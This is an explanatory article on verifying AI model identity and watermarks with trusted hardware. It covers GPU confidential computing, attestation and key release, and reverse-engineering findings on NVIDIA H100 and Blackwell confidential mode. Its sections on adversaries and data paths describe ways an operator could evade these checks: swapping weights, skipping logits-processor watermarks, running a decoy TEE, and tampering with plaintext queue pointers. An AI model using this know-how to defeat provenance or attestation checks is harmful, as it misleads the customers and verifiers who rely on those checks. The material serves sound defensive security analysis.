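# Running AI models on GPUs and other accelerators in trusted devices: protecting model identity and watermarks in hardware

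## How a model runs across a processor and an accelerator

AI models do nearly all their arithmetic on accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying large matrices. Data centres mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs) for this, and recent phones and laptops have a smaller kind of accelerator, the neural processing unit (NPU). Both need a general-purpose processor (CPU) to load the model onto them, submit each piece of work and read back the results. The CPU, its memory and its system software form the host. The operator is the person or company that administers the machine.

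The operator therefore controls what goes into the accelerator and what comes out. A cloud company could charge for a large model and answer from a small one. An image generator's developer may want every picture to carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find, but a laptop owner running the generator could switch the watermark off. A remote user sees only the output and has little way to tell. Chip makers have added hardware that shuts out even the operator's own software. Whether this hardware can be used to verify which model ran and whether the watermark was added depends on where each step runs.

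### A text request from start to finish

On NVIDIA's GPUs, which dominate AI data centres, a program always starts on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the guide to its CUDA software, calls a function that runs on the GPU a kernel, and starting one a launch. Data and commands travel between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards, or NVIDIA's own NVLink. The sample program in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, which adds two lists of numbers, shows the typical sequence. Its host code, which runs on the CPU, reserves space in the GPU's memory, copies the lists there, launches the kernel, waits for it to finish, and copies the sums back.

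Serving a language model repeats this pattern thousands of times a second. vLLM is one of the most widely used open-source programs for serving models, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces its code as of August 2025. At start-up, vLLM chooses a GPU, builds the model's structure and loads its weights, the billions of learned numbers that distinguish one model from another. The weights go from disk into host memory, then across the PCIe link into GPU memory, where they stay. vLLM sets aside part of the remaining GPU memory for a cache, then records CUDA graphs, which are sequences of kernels that the host can replay with a single command.

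When a prompt arrives, the host tokenizes it by cutting the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and replacing each with a number. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* that the host tokenizes the entire conversation at every turn of a chat, even when the GPU still has most of it cached. The host also attaches the request's settings and puts the request in a queue, from which a scheduler picks the work for the next step.

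The token numbers then go to the GPU. In a phase called prefill, the GPU runs the whole prompt through the model, in one pass or, for long prompts, several. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the GPU stores them in the KV cache because processing later tokens requires them. The model then generates output one token at a time. Each decode step processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

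Every step ends in a list of logits, one score zᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. The software converts them to probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the temperature T sets how evenly the probability spreads, and draws one token at random. Most services narrow the draw first. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of the chosen token goes back to the host; vLLM has a function that copies it out of GPU memory and waits until the copy is complete. The host turns the number into text, checks whether the answer has ended and, if it hasn't, starts the next step.

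The host takes part in generating every token. Chung and colleagues count at least one intervention per token, and the number of separate commands is far higher. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, calculated that vLLM submitted about 185 pieces of work to the GPU in each decode step of a nine-billion-parameter model. Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026), in *Blink*, showed how much the GPU depends on the host by running a file-compression program on the host next to vLLM. Output fell from 7,475 tokens per second to 1,961. The kernels took as long on the GPU as before, but output fell because the GPU was idle between commands.

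Engineers are now moving some of this work off the host for speed. vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, a rewrite announced in March 2026, prepares inputs and samples tokens in GPU kernels, then copies the results to the host in the background. The host still queues the work, and vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes some kernels that read the prompt's tokens directly from host memory. Blink moves much more of the work off the host. A processor on the network card tokenizes the prompt and writes it directly into GPU memory, and a kernel that never exits does the scheduling and sampling. The host loads the model once and then takes no part in handling requests.

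Although the host in a Blink server is idle, it isn't locked out. Whoever administers the server can stop it and restart it with other weights, and the same person administers the network card. Siavashi and colleagues built the prototype to make serving faster and steadier, and it does. For model identity, the main lesson is that even a redesign this radical still relies on the host to load the weights.

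### An image on a laptop

Microsoft's *Get started with AI Image Generation* describes image generation on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with an NPU. The model is a version of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and runs only on the NPU. Because it takes up several gigabytes, Windows Update downloads it only when an application first needs it, and the user can later delete it in the settings.

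The application passes in a text prompt and a few settings, such as a random seed and a maximum number of steps. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps; Microsoft's sample code allows up to six. Windows then returns the finished picture to the application as a buffer of pixels. To watermark the picture, software has to add the mark during generation or alter the pixels afterwards. Finally, the application writes the picture to a file, to which it can attach signed metadata about the picture's origin.

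Microsoft tells developers to provide such metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. This is only guidance. The interface works without the metadata, and the sample code passes the pixels straight to a routine that saves a PNG file. The user, operator and owner of a laptop are usually the same person, so nobody else is there to notice if that person leaves the metadata out.

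### Where the host can interfere

Both paths have the same weak points. The table follows them in order, for a machine without any special protection.

| Stage | What someone in control of the host could do | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk or in host memory | Substitute another model, a compressed copy or a retrained version | Identity; also the watermark, if the weights produce it |
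| Start-up settings | Change the tokenizer, add an adapter (a small set of extra weights), leave out the watermarking code | Both |
| Prompt on the host | Insert hidden instructions, cut the conversation short, forward the request to a different machine | Both |
| Kernels and GPU memory | Load altered kernels, overwrite the weights after someone has checked them | Both |
| Sampling, or the image model's steps | Change the temperature or seed, skip the watermark, use the wrong key | Both |
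| Read-back to the host | Replace the output, or rewrite it until the watermark fades | Both |
| Reply or saved file | Attach another model's name, strip or replace the metadata | The claimed identity |

Swapping the weights is quick. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of 51.6 gigabytes per second from host to GPU on an unprotected machine. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, transfers in about a third of a second. Reading the model from disk may take longer, but an operator can avoid that delay by keeping several models in host memory.

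The watermark is even easier to lose. Google's *SynthID* for text is a logits processor, a small program that uses secret keys to adjust the scores after top-k and top-p have narrowed the choice. It runs only if the caller passes a watermarking configuration with the request to generate text. Otherwise, the same model produces the same kind of text without a watermark. Serving programs leave the choice to whoever starts the server. vLLM loads the custom logits processors named in the launch command. The model server in NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing* also takes them from a launch argument, then calls them at every step.

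An operator can also drop a watermark without malicious intent. When vLLM announced Model Runner V2, the new code did not yet support logits processors. An operator who switched to it for speed would have had to give up a text watermark that relied on them. vLLM has since added support.

The rows on forwarding and read-back deserve more attention than they usually get. Forwarding the request to a different machine defeats any check limited to the first, however thorough. Read-back comes after all the steps on the accelerator, so even a perfectly protected GPU does not help if the host can replace the text before the customer receives it.

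### Names, serial numbers and measurements

Model identity covers the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and the serving code. A change in any of them can change the output. For example, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in AWQ, a compressed format that stores each weight in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen. The compressed version needs much less memory, but its weights are different numbers and some of its answers will differ. These differences matter to a customer who has paid for the full version, even though many people would call the two the same model.

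The model name in a server's reply can't prove which model the server runs, because the operator sets that text. A serial number that the manufacturer builds into a chip is harder to fake, but it identifies only the chip and stays the same whichever model the chip runs.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash that identifies a file's contents. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, computes a short value from the file, written H(weights) when the file holds the model's weights. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 value. If the developer publishes the hash of the genuine weights, anyone with a copy of the file can compute its hash and compare the two.

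A hash doesn't show whether two models are similar. The AWQ copy and the original have unrelated hashes, so a verifier needs a list of every version the developer accepts. A hash also describes a set of bits only at the moment it is computed. If the host hashes the weights on disk and then loads a different file, the hash is correct but doesn't identify the model that is running. Proving that an output came from the measured weights also requires linking the measurement to the computation, and the computation to the text or picture it produced.

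### Watermarks and signed provenance records

A watermark and a signed provenance record fail in different ways, though people often treat them as two versions of one thing. A watermark is part of the content, as a slight bias in word choice or a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive copying and some editing. Google says SynthID's text watermark can withstand edits such as cropping, changes to a few words and mild paraphrase, but that edits like thorough rewriting or translation greatly weaken it. Detection is probabilistic, and Google's detector returns one of three results: watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

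A signed provenance record, such as C2PA's, is stored with the content as metadata. The signer computes a hash of the file and signs it together with a statement of how the file was made, so any later change to the content breaks the match. However, the record is trivial to remove, because a screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata. Text copied out of a chat window also loses its record.

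Neither a watermark nor a signature establishes a model's identity on its own. According to Google, models with the same tokenizer can share a SynthID configuration and a detector, so a positive result suggests that someone with the keys applied the watermark, but not which model they used. Google also warns that if the configuration leaked, others could trivially copy the watermark. A signature proves which key signed the record, but if the signing program takes the model's name from the host, the host can supply a false name and have it signed with a genuine key.

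The hardware would have to protect the code and secret key that embed the watermark. Google does not claim that SynthID can do this alone, and writes that it is "not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries from causing harm".

### Roots of trust, attestation and key release

A hash is useful only if a trustworthy party computes it, but on an ordinary server the operator's own software computes it. Hardware protection starts with a root of trust, a component that the manufacturer builds into the chip with a secret inside, usually a private signing key. Every other check on the device depends on this component.

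The first use of the root of trust is measured boot. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before handing over control, and a protected register accumulates the results:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where m is the latest measurement and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software that starts later can add to the register but cannot set it back. If the operator slips in an altered system early on, the final value comes out wrong, whatever the altered system does afterwards.

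In attestation, the hardware signs these measurements with its protected key, and the machine sends the signed report to a remote party. That party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It normally also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so the operator can't resend an old report.

Attestation shows what code started, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop the operator from reading or changing memory afterwards. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists three properties of a TEE: not even the operating system can reach its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP apply this protection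 to a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. AI models also need this protection on the accelerator, and NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode for this since its H100 GPU.

Key release makes access to the model's weights depend on attestation. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management service. The program inside the TEE sends that service its attestation report, which includes a temporary public key. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and only the program inside the TEE can decrypt the result. The operator can store and transport the encrypted weights but cannot read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the service's access policy can give themselves permission to decrypt, and that when the service runs in a cloud company's data centre, that company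 also has access to the service.

The standard design mainly protects secrecy. Identity and watermarking require that nobody can substitute or skip a component, which the design doesn't ensure automatically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program inside the TEE as a general loader that contains no model, and the same program may serve many models. Its attestation can therefore be valid even when the weights are the wrong ones. To establish the model's identity, either the signed report must include the weights' hash, or the measured program must refuse any weights except the right ones.

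Key release can support a watermark if the weights can be decrypted only inside a program that always applies the watermark. This works only if the weights are secret. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it on an ordinary GPU, so people can avoid a protected program's watermark by not using that program.

### Three adversaries

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. A remote intruder, who breaks in over the network through a software flaw or a stolen password, might swap a model or disable a watermark against the operator's wishes. The operator can patch the flaw, study the logs, reinstall the machine and call the police. Ordinary server security draws on decades of experience with such intruders, and it assumes that the administrator is one of the defenders.

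That assumption fails when the operator has full software control. Such an adversary already controls the logs, system software, network and start-up commands, and can edit any check that runs as a normal program on the host. The operator may also have a motive to substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run. TEEs are meant for this case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine that hosts it.

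The operator can still bypass these protections without breaking any hardware. It can start an old version of the protected program that has a known flaw, as long as the key service still accepts that version's measurements. It can also run the program in debugging mode if the verifier does not check for it. The simplest method is to keep the TEE running only for appearance and answer customers from a different server.

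The third adversary owns the machine and has physical access to it. They can open the case, attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, or disturb the power supply at a chosen instant. They can also carry out a cold boot attack, in which they chill the memory chips, cut the power and read the data that remains. They can take their time, work unobserved and replace a machine that breaks. Every laptop owner is in this position, as is a cloud company that decides to examine its own servers.

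An adversary with physical access can also attack the root of trust itself, because its secret key is inside a chip that the adversary is holding. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold boot attacks among the hardware risks. They cite the research organisation RAND, which calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. They also quote a more modest aim from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind the standard definitions: access to the protected data should not be "an economically or logically viable attack during execution".

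How much effort an attack is worth depends on what the attacker gets from it. Spending weeks extracting the memory of one machine yields one copy of its contents, but an extracted attestation key lets the attacker sign false reports on any computer, for any model and any watermark setting, until the manufacturer revokes the key.

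## What design documents and reverse engineering show about protected GPUs

GPU confidential mode attaches a GPU to a confidential virtual machine, forming a single protected area that excludes the rest of the server. The basic design has stayed the same since the H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Most existing AI programs run in this mode without changes. NVIDIA publishes overviews, patents and the source code of some drivers, but it keeps the GPU's firmware and the main CUDA libraries secret, so outsiders have trouble checking most of the claims in its documents.

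In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the H100's design from the software around it. They added logging code to two open-source NVIDIA drivers and replaced OpenSSL, a common encryption library, with a copy that recorded the calls it received. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine.

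### Who the mode protects, and from whom

Gu and colleagues set out a threat model for the mode in which the attacker may control the host's operating system, its start-up firmware and its hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The attacker may also read and alter traffic on the PCIe link, install different firmware on the GPU or remove the card. The model excludes denial of service, because anyone who controls the power supply can switch the machine off. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

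In confidential mode, the confidential virtual machine is trusted and has full authority over the GPU, so the mode protects whoever controls the virtual machine. If an AI company rents a server from a cloud provider, the mode protects the AI company from the cloud provider, but it doesn't protect the AI company's customers from the AI company, which can load any model into its virtual machine. Those customers need proof of what the virtual machine is running, as well as proof that the GPU is in confidential mode.

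The server's administrator can also turn the mode off. The setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. The hardware deletes the encryption keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the host again, so the administrator shouldn't be able to recover earlier data. A verifier who asks for a new attestation report will see the change.

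### Four kinds of engine and a signed boot chain

The H100 contains several small processors besides the ones that do the arithmetic for AI models. Gu and colleagues found four kinds of engine that matter to confidential mode.

| Engine | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks NVIDIA's signatures on later firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver, encrypts and decrypts management commands |
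| SEC2, a security processor | Sets up protected memory, produces the attestation report, checks signed commands, wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting it on the way in and encrypting it on the way out |

The boot chain starts with the FSP, whose permanent start-up code checks the FSP's firmware. On some servers, a separate security controller made by Microchip checks that firmware first.

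The GSP starts next, using firmware that comes from outside the GPU. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine places two firmware images in unprotected memory and sends the FSP the address of the first. The FSP copies that image and verifies NVIDIA's signature. Once the first image is running, it copies and verifies the second, which has many more functions, and the GSP starts from that second image. The host can alter either image while it is in unprotected memory, but the altered image will fail the signature check.

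The GSP then starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post that Gu and colleagues cite. This handover happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA made the firmware. NVIDIA has also signed older versions, some of which may have known flaws, so a verifier still has to check which version is running.

### Session keys and staging buffers

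After the boot chain, the driver and the GPU need keys that are kept secret from the host. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and setting up an encrypted session with it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the central step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private number with a value the other side sends. Both sides get the same secret, but someone who records the messages can't compute it.

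The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic to SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, because each direction of transfer uses one key for the operating system and another for ordinary programs.

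The GPU also sets aside most of its memory as the compute protected region, which holds data in plaintext so that the GPU can calculate at full speed. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing the region over PCIe. Once a compute engine has accessed the region, the hardware blocks that engine from reaching any other memory, and any attempt causes a fault. A malicious or faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write secrets into memory that the host can read. Data has to leave through a copy engine or the GSP, which encrypts it.

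These barriers create a practical problem. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host processor can't write into the GPU's protected region. NVIDIA's solution is a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that both sides and the host can access. A block of model weights would reach the GPU in four steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the block in private memory.
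2. It copies the encrypted block into the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the block across the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block and decrypts it into the protected region.

Results return by the same route in reverse. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the encryption method as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which produces two outputs for each message:

(cₙ, tₙ) = AES-GCM(K, IVₙ, mₙ).

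Here mₙ is the nth message, K is the key, and IVₙ is a value that changes with every message. Encryption produces the encrypted message cₙ and an authentication tag tₙ. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ, so the host can't alter an encrypted block without the receiver noticing. Replaying an old block also fails, because the receiver keeps its own count of messages and will already have moved on to a later IV.

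If NVIDIA's software applies the tags to model weights, they help protect the model's identity by preventing the host from changing the weights between their measurement and their arrival on the GPU. The tags don't prevent the virtual machine from loading the wrong weights, because the copy engine accepts whatever the virtual machine encrypts.

### What GPU attestation measures

GPU attestation starts in the factory. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU's fuses, microscopic parts that nobody can reset afterwards. The key is unique to the chip, and the evidence that Gu and colleagues gathered indicates that only SEC2 can read it. At boot, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key:

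attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements).

Different firmware should produce a different attestation key, because the key is calculated partly from the firmware measurements. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation report.

A verifier first checks a chain of five certificates: NVIDIA's root certificate, one for the chip model, one for the provisioner that certifies individual devices, one for the device itself, and one for the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the others. Since someone could have tampered with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

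The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. For each of these two versions, the verifier downloads a signed file of reference values from NVIDIA. It compares every record with the allowed values in these files, and the GPU fails verification if any record doesn't match.

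NVIDIA supplies the device key, the root certificate, the revocation service and the reference values, so anyone who accepts a GPU attestation trusts NVIDIA to keep its signing keys safe and to publish correct reference values.

**The report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration and does not measure the AI model's weights.** NVIDIA issues the reference values for each driver and VBIOS version and can't know which model a customer will load, so the values can't cover that model's weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs may run only after attestation has succeeded, so no weights have reached the GPU when it produces the report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so there is normally no later report that would include them.

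Two servers with the same GPU model, driver and firmware can therefore both pass attestation while running different AI models. If a GPU kernel applies the watermark, its code arrives after attestation, along with the other kernels, so the GPU will pass the same check whether the watermark is on or off.

Evidence about the weights has to come from the confidential virtual machine, which has its own attestation. Software in that machine can hash the weights before sending them to the GPU, as prototypes such as PAL*M do. NVIDIA's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's, so key release can depend on both reports.

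That arrangement depends on the virtual machine's software to set up the session with the right GPU and check the GPU's report. Someone who can forge the processor's attestation can claim to be running that software while running something else. The TEE.fail attack exploited this weakness.

A protected GPU also doesn't require attestation. According to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its August 2025 software, the driver accepts no work until either the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. Whoever controls the virtual machine can therefore run models without attestation.

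The GPU also has a developer mode, which keeps the encryption but opens performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. In this mode the ready bit is already set at boot. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, but a remote customer has to check the attestation result to detect this, because the server can still answer requests.

### The register scan

Gu and colleagues also tested how well the firewall hides the GPU from the host. A GPU has many registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change them through a range of memory addresses called BAR0. Confidential mode filters access to this range.

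The researchers wrote a program that read the H100's entire 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. They ran the program once in each mode.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The filter clearly hides most of the fields that are readable in ordinary mode. About one field in 13 returned a value in that mode, compared with about one in 4,000 in confidential mode. NVIDIA says it leaves some registers accessible because the host needs them to manage the card, but it doesn't publish a full list of what they do. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain the 1,042 that remain accessible.

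The number alone doesn't show whether those registers are harmless. Most may hold routine information such as a temperature or a version number, but a single register with a sensitive function could matter more than the other 1,041. A zero is also ambiguous, because the filter returns it both for hidden registers and for addresses that have no register. The program also didn't try to write to the registers, and write access would matter most to an attacker who wants to change how a model runs.

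### Six data paths between host and GPU

The scan tested what the host can reach directly. Gu and colleagues also identified and examined six paths for data that must cross between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Data path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, but plaintext headers and queue positions that the host can change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents, but the time taken gives away something about the size |
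| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents; the host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between host and GPU | Mostly encrypted, but the queue that sets the system up is in plaintext |
| Memory wiping | Signed but unencrypted commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the code is closed |

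The path for management commands had the most visible weakness. The driver encrypts each command before placing it in a queue in shared memory, but the queue's headers and a table listing the location of every part of the queue stay in plaintext.

The first entry in this table is the table's own address, so an attacker who controls the host can find the table just by searching memory page by page for a value that matches its own location. From the table, the attacker can find the queue and watch commands enter and leave it. The attacker can also change the two pointers that mark the next command to read and the next free space to write.

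The attacker can't read or forge a command this way, but Gu and colleagues warn that changing the pointers could repeat, reorder or skip commands. They don't report carrying out this attack.

The timing leak is milder. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone watching the queue could use the difference to guess roughly how much data had moved.

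Unified virtual memory has a stronger defence. SEC2 sets up 16 pairs of protected channels for it, using a plaintext queue. An attacker could point the queue at different commands, but SEC2 checks a signature on every command and should refuse any that the driver didn't sign.

Memory wiping also relies on signatures, so the host can read the commands but can't change them. However, the host could tamper with the signal that reports a finished wipe, because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, and its signals return unprotected. The driver might then treat some data as erased before the GPU has erased it.

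These leaks mostly reveal activity rather than the contents of messages, which stayed encrypted wherever the researchers could look. Model identity and watermarking depend more on integrity than on secrecy, so the pointers and completion signals are the most concerning findings for them, but the study does not show that a host could use them to replace a model's weights or skip a watermark. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

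The sixth path, CUDA's, matters most here because it carries the model's weights, the code of every kernel and the commands that start each one. The researchers saw the CUDA library fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but nearly everything after that happened inside closed code. Their account of how CUDA protects weights and kernels is therefore, in their words, "reasoned speculation" based on what the design would require.

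Asad and Grunseid addressed a small part of this gap on a newer GPU, the B200. They counted calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while copying 8.25 GiB of data from the GPU to the virtual machine. The 17,505 calls they recorded processed 8.44 GiB in total, so bulk data on this path evidently arrives encrypted. However, they did not test tampering with the data or examine the commands that launch kernels. A watermark that runs as a GPU kernel needs those commands to arrive complete and in the right order.

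### What outsiders can't establish about a closed chip

Gu and colleagues could observe messages entering and leaving the GPU, but had to infer what happened inside. NVIDIA's own sources sometimes conflicted. In a conference talk, NVIDIA said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. The researchers argue that this discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is a fair argument for a customer who already trusts the whole chip, but someone looking for flaws in the attestation code would still want to know which processor runs it.

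Measurements by outsiders have similar limits. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that starting kernels on the newer Blackwell chips was much slower with several GPUs than with one. They couldn't find the reason and wrote that NVIDIA would be better placed to explain it.

They also gave a standard Linux feature, SWIOTLB, as an example of where the staging buffer is located. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB and found that only disk and network traffic used it, while NVIDIA's driver managed separate buffers for the GPU. The traced result is better evidence, but the disagreement is notable because both teams ran the same kind of system and the buffer is a basic part of it.

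Reverse engineering is good at finding specific exposures, such as the plaintext header that Gu and colleagues located in shared memory, but much weaker at proving that something is absent. Their study can't rule out a flaw in the GPU's firmware, an undocumented debugging function or a leaked signing key. Checking for the first two would require access to the firmware's source code and the chip's design, and the third depends on NVIDIA's internal practices.

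The results are also specific to the one VBIOS version and two generations of driver that the researchers used, and the design was changing as they worked. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key that had other uses. Later drivers have two keys just for wiping, one of which isn't used yet. A new driver could fix some of the exposures and add others.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

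Newer GPUs encrypt more of the system. The table compares the main NVIDIA products.

| GPU | Link between host and GPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted, with staging buffers | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Blackwell for data centres (B200, B300) | Encrypted, with staging buffers | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Almost certainly plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted, with staging buffers | None; one GPU per virtual machine as of August 2025 | Encrypted |
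| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Inside one protected domain | Inside one protected domain | Protected; NVIDIA's product page doesn't mention encryption |

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share the work and exchange partial results over NVLink for every token. On Hopper, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. Other users can't access this hardware, but data still crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA left it unencrypted for speed, according to a company presentation that Gu and colleagues cite.

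The danger to model identity is tampering. Someone with physical access who could intercept traffic at a switch might change the partial results in transit. The model's output would then change even though every GPU still held the correct weights, so a hash of the weights would not detect the tampering.

Blackwell chips have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, but the feature could not be used until after the chips were released. NVIDIA's August 2025 software supported only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the feature for the B200 and B300.

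Not all Blackwell products support confidential mode. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, says that the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, does not.

Sources disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the memory of data-centre GPUs. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps a model's weights encrypted in GPU memory on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, but Verma and Drean write that HBM stays unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Both teams were measuring speed, and neither tested whether the memory was encrypted.

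NVIDIA's documents support Verma and Drean. The August 2025 release notes describe confidential mode for the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in nearly identical terms, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry states that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur presents NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell and never lists HBM encryption as a feature. It makes one loose reference to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", in a passage about cutting off a customer's access, but gives no technical detail.

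The difference between the two products also makes engineering sense, because a probe can reach the wires to external memory chips much more easily than the connections inside a sealed package. NVIDIA has not stated outright in these documents that the B200 leaves its HBM unencrypted, but the inference is strong.

An operator attacking through software can't exploit the fact that HBM is unencrypted, because the firewall still blocks access. The risk comes from someone who can open the package and probe the connections while the GPU is running. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA excludes it from the attacks confidential mode is meant to stop.

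According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them into one security domain, which would allow a very large model to run without its data leaving the protected area. Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell has mostly relied on a virtual machine protected by Intel's or AMD's technology. NVIDIA also makes the Vera CPUs, so a customer of a Vera Rubin rack would rely on one manufacturer for both the CPUs and the GPUs. *Confidential AI Solutions* is a short marketing page, and much weaker evidence than a study like the one of the H100.

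### Direct access with TDISP and TDX Connect

Many of the exposures that Gu and colleagues found come from adapting old software to staging buffers. Programmers had to decide how to protect each existing data structure, and some stayed in plaintext. A newer approach lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts everything on the link.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is the standard for how a virtual machine accepts a device into its protected area and removes it. TDISP works with SPDM, which authenticates the device, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic.

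When the host assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements. It passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the processor gives the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory, and a marker on each packet identifies the traffic as trusted. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The processor and the GPU must both support the standard, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through.

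Direct access would remove the main reason for keeping queues and pointers in memory that the host can change. The GPU's attestation report would still omit the model's weights, since TDISP checks the device and its firmware.

The hardware has been ahead of the software. Intel announced in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the approach on Blackwell. According to the release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 590 driver still offered only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

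Linux 6.19 added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. A month later, Xu (2026) proposed 31 changes in the patch series *PCI/TSM* to make link encryption work with TDX Connect. Xu was aiming for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". In June 2026, Verma and Drean wrote that direct encrypted access still awaited support in Linux and elsewhere. It is reasonable to assume that a protected NVIDIA server from this period uses staging buffers unless its operator can show otherwise.

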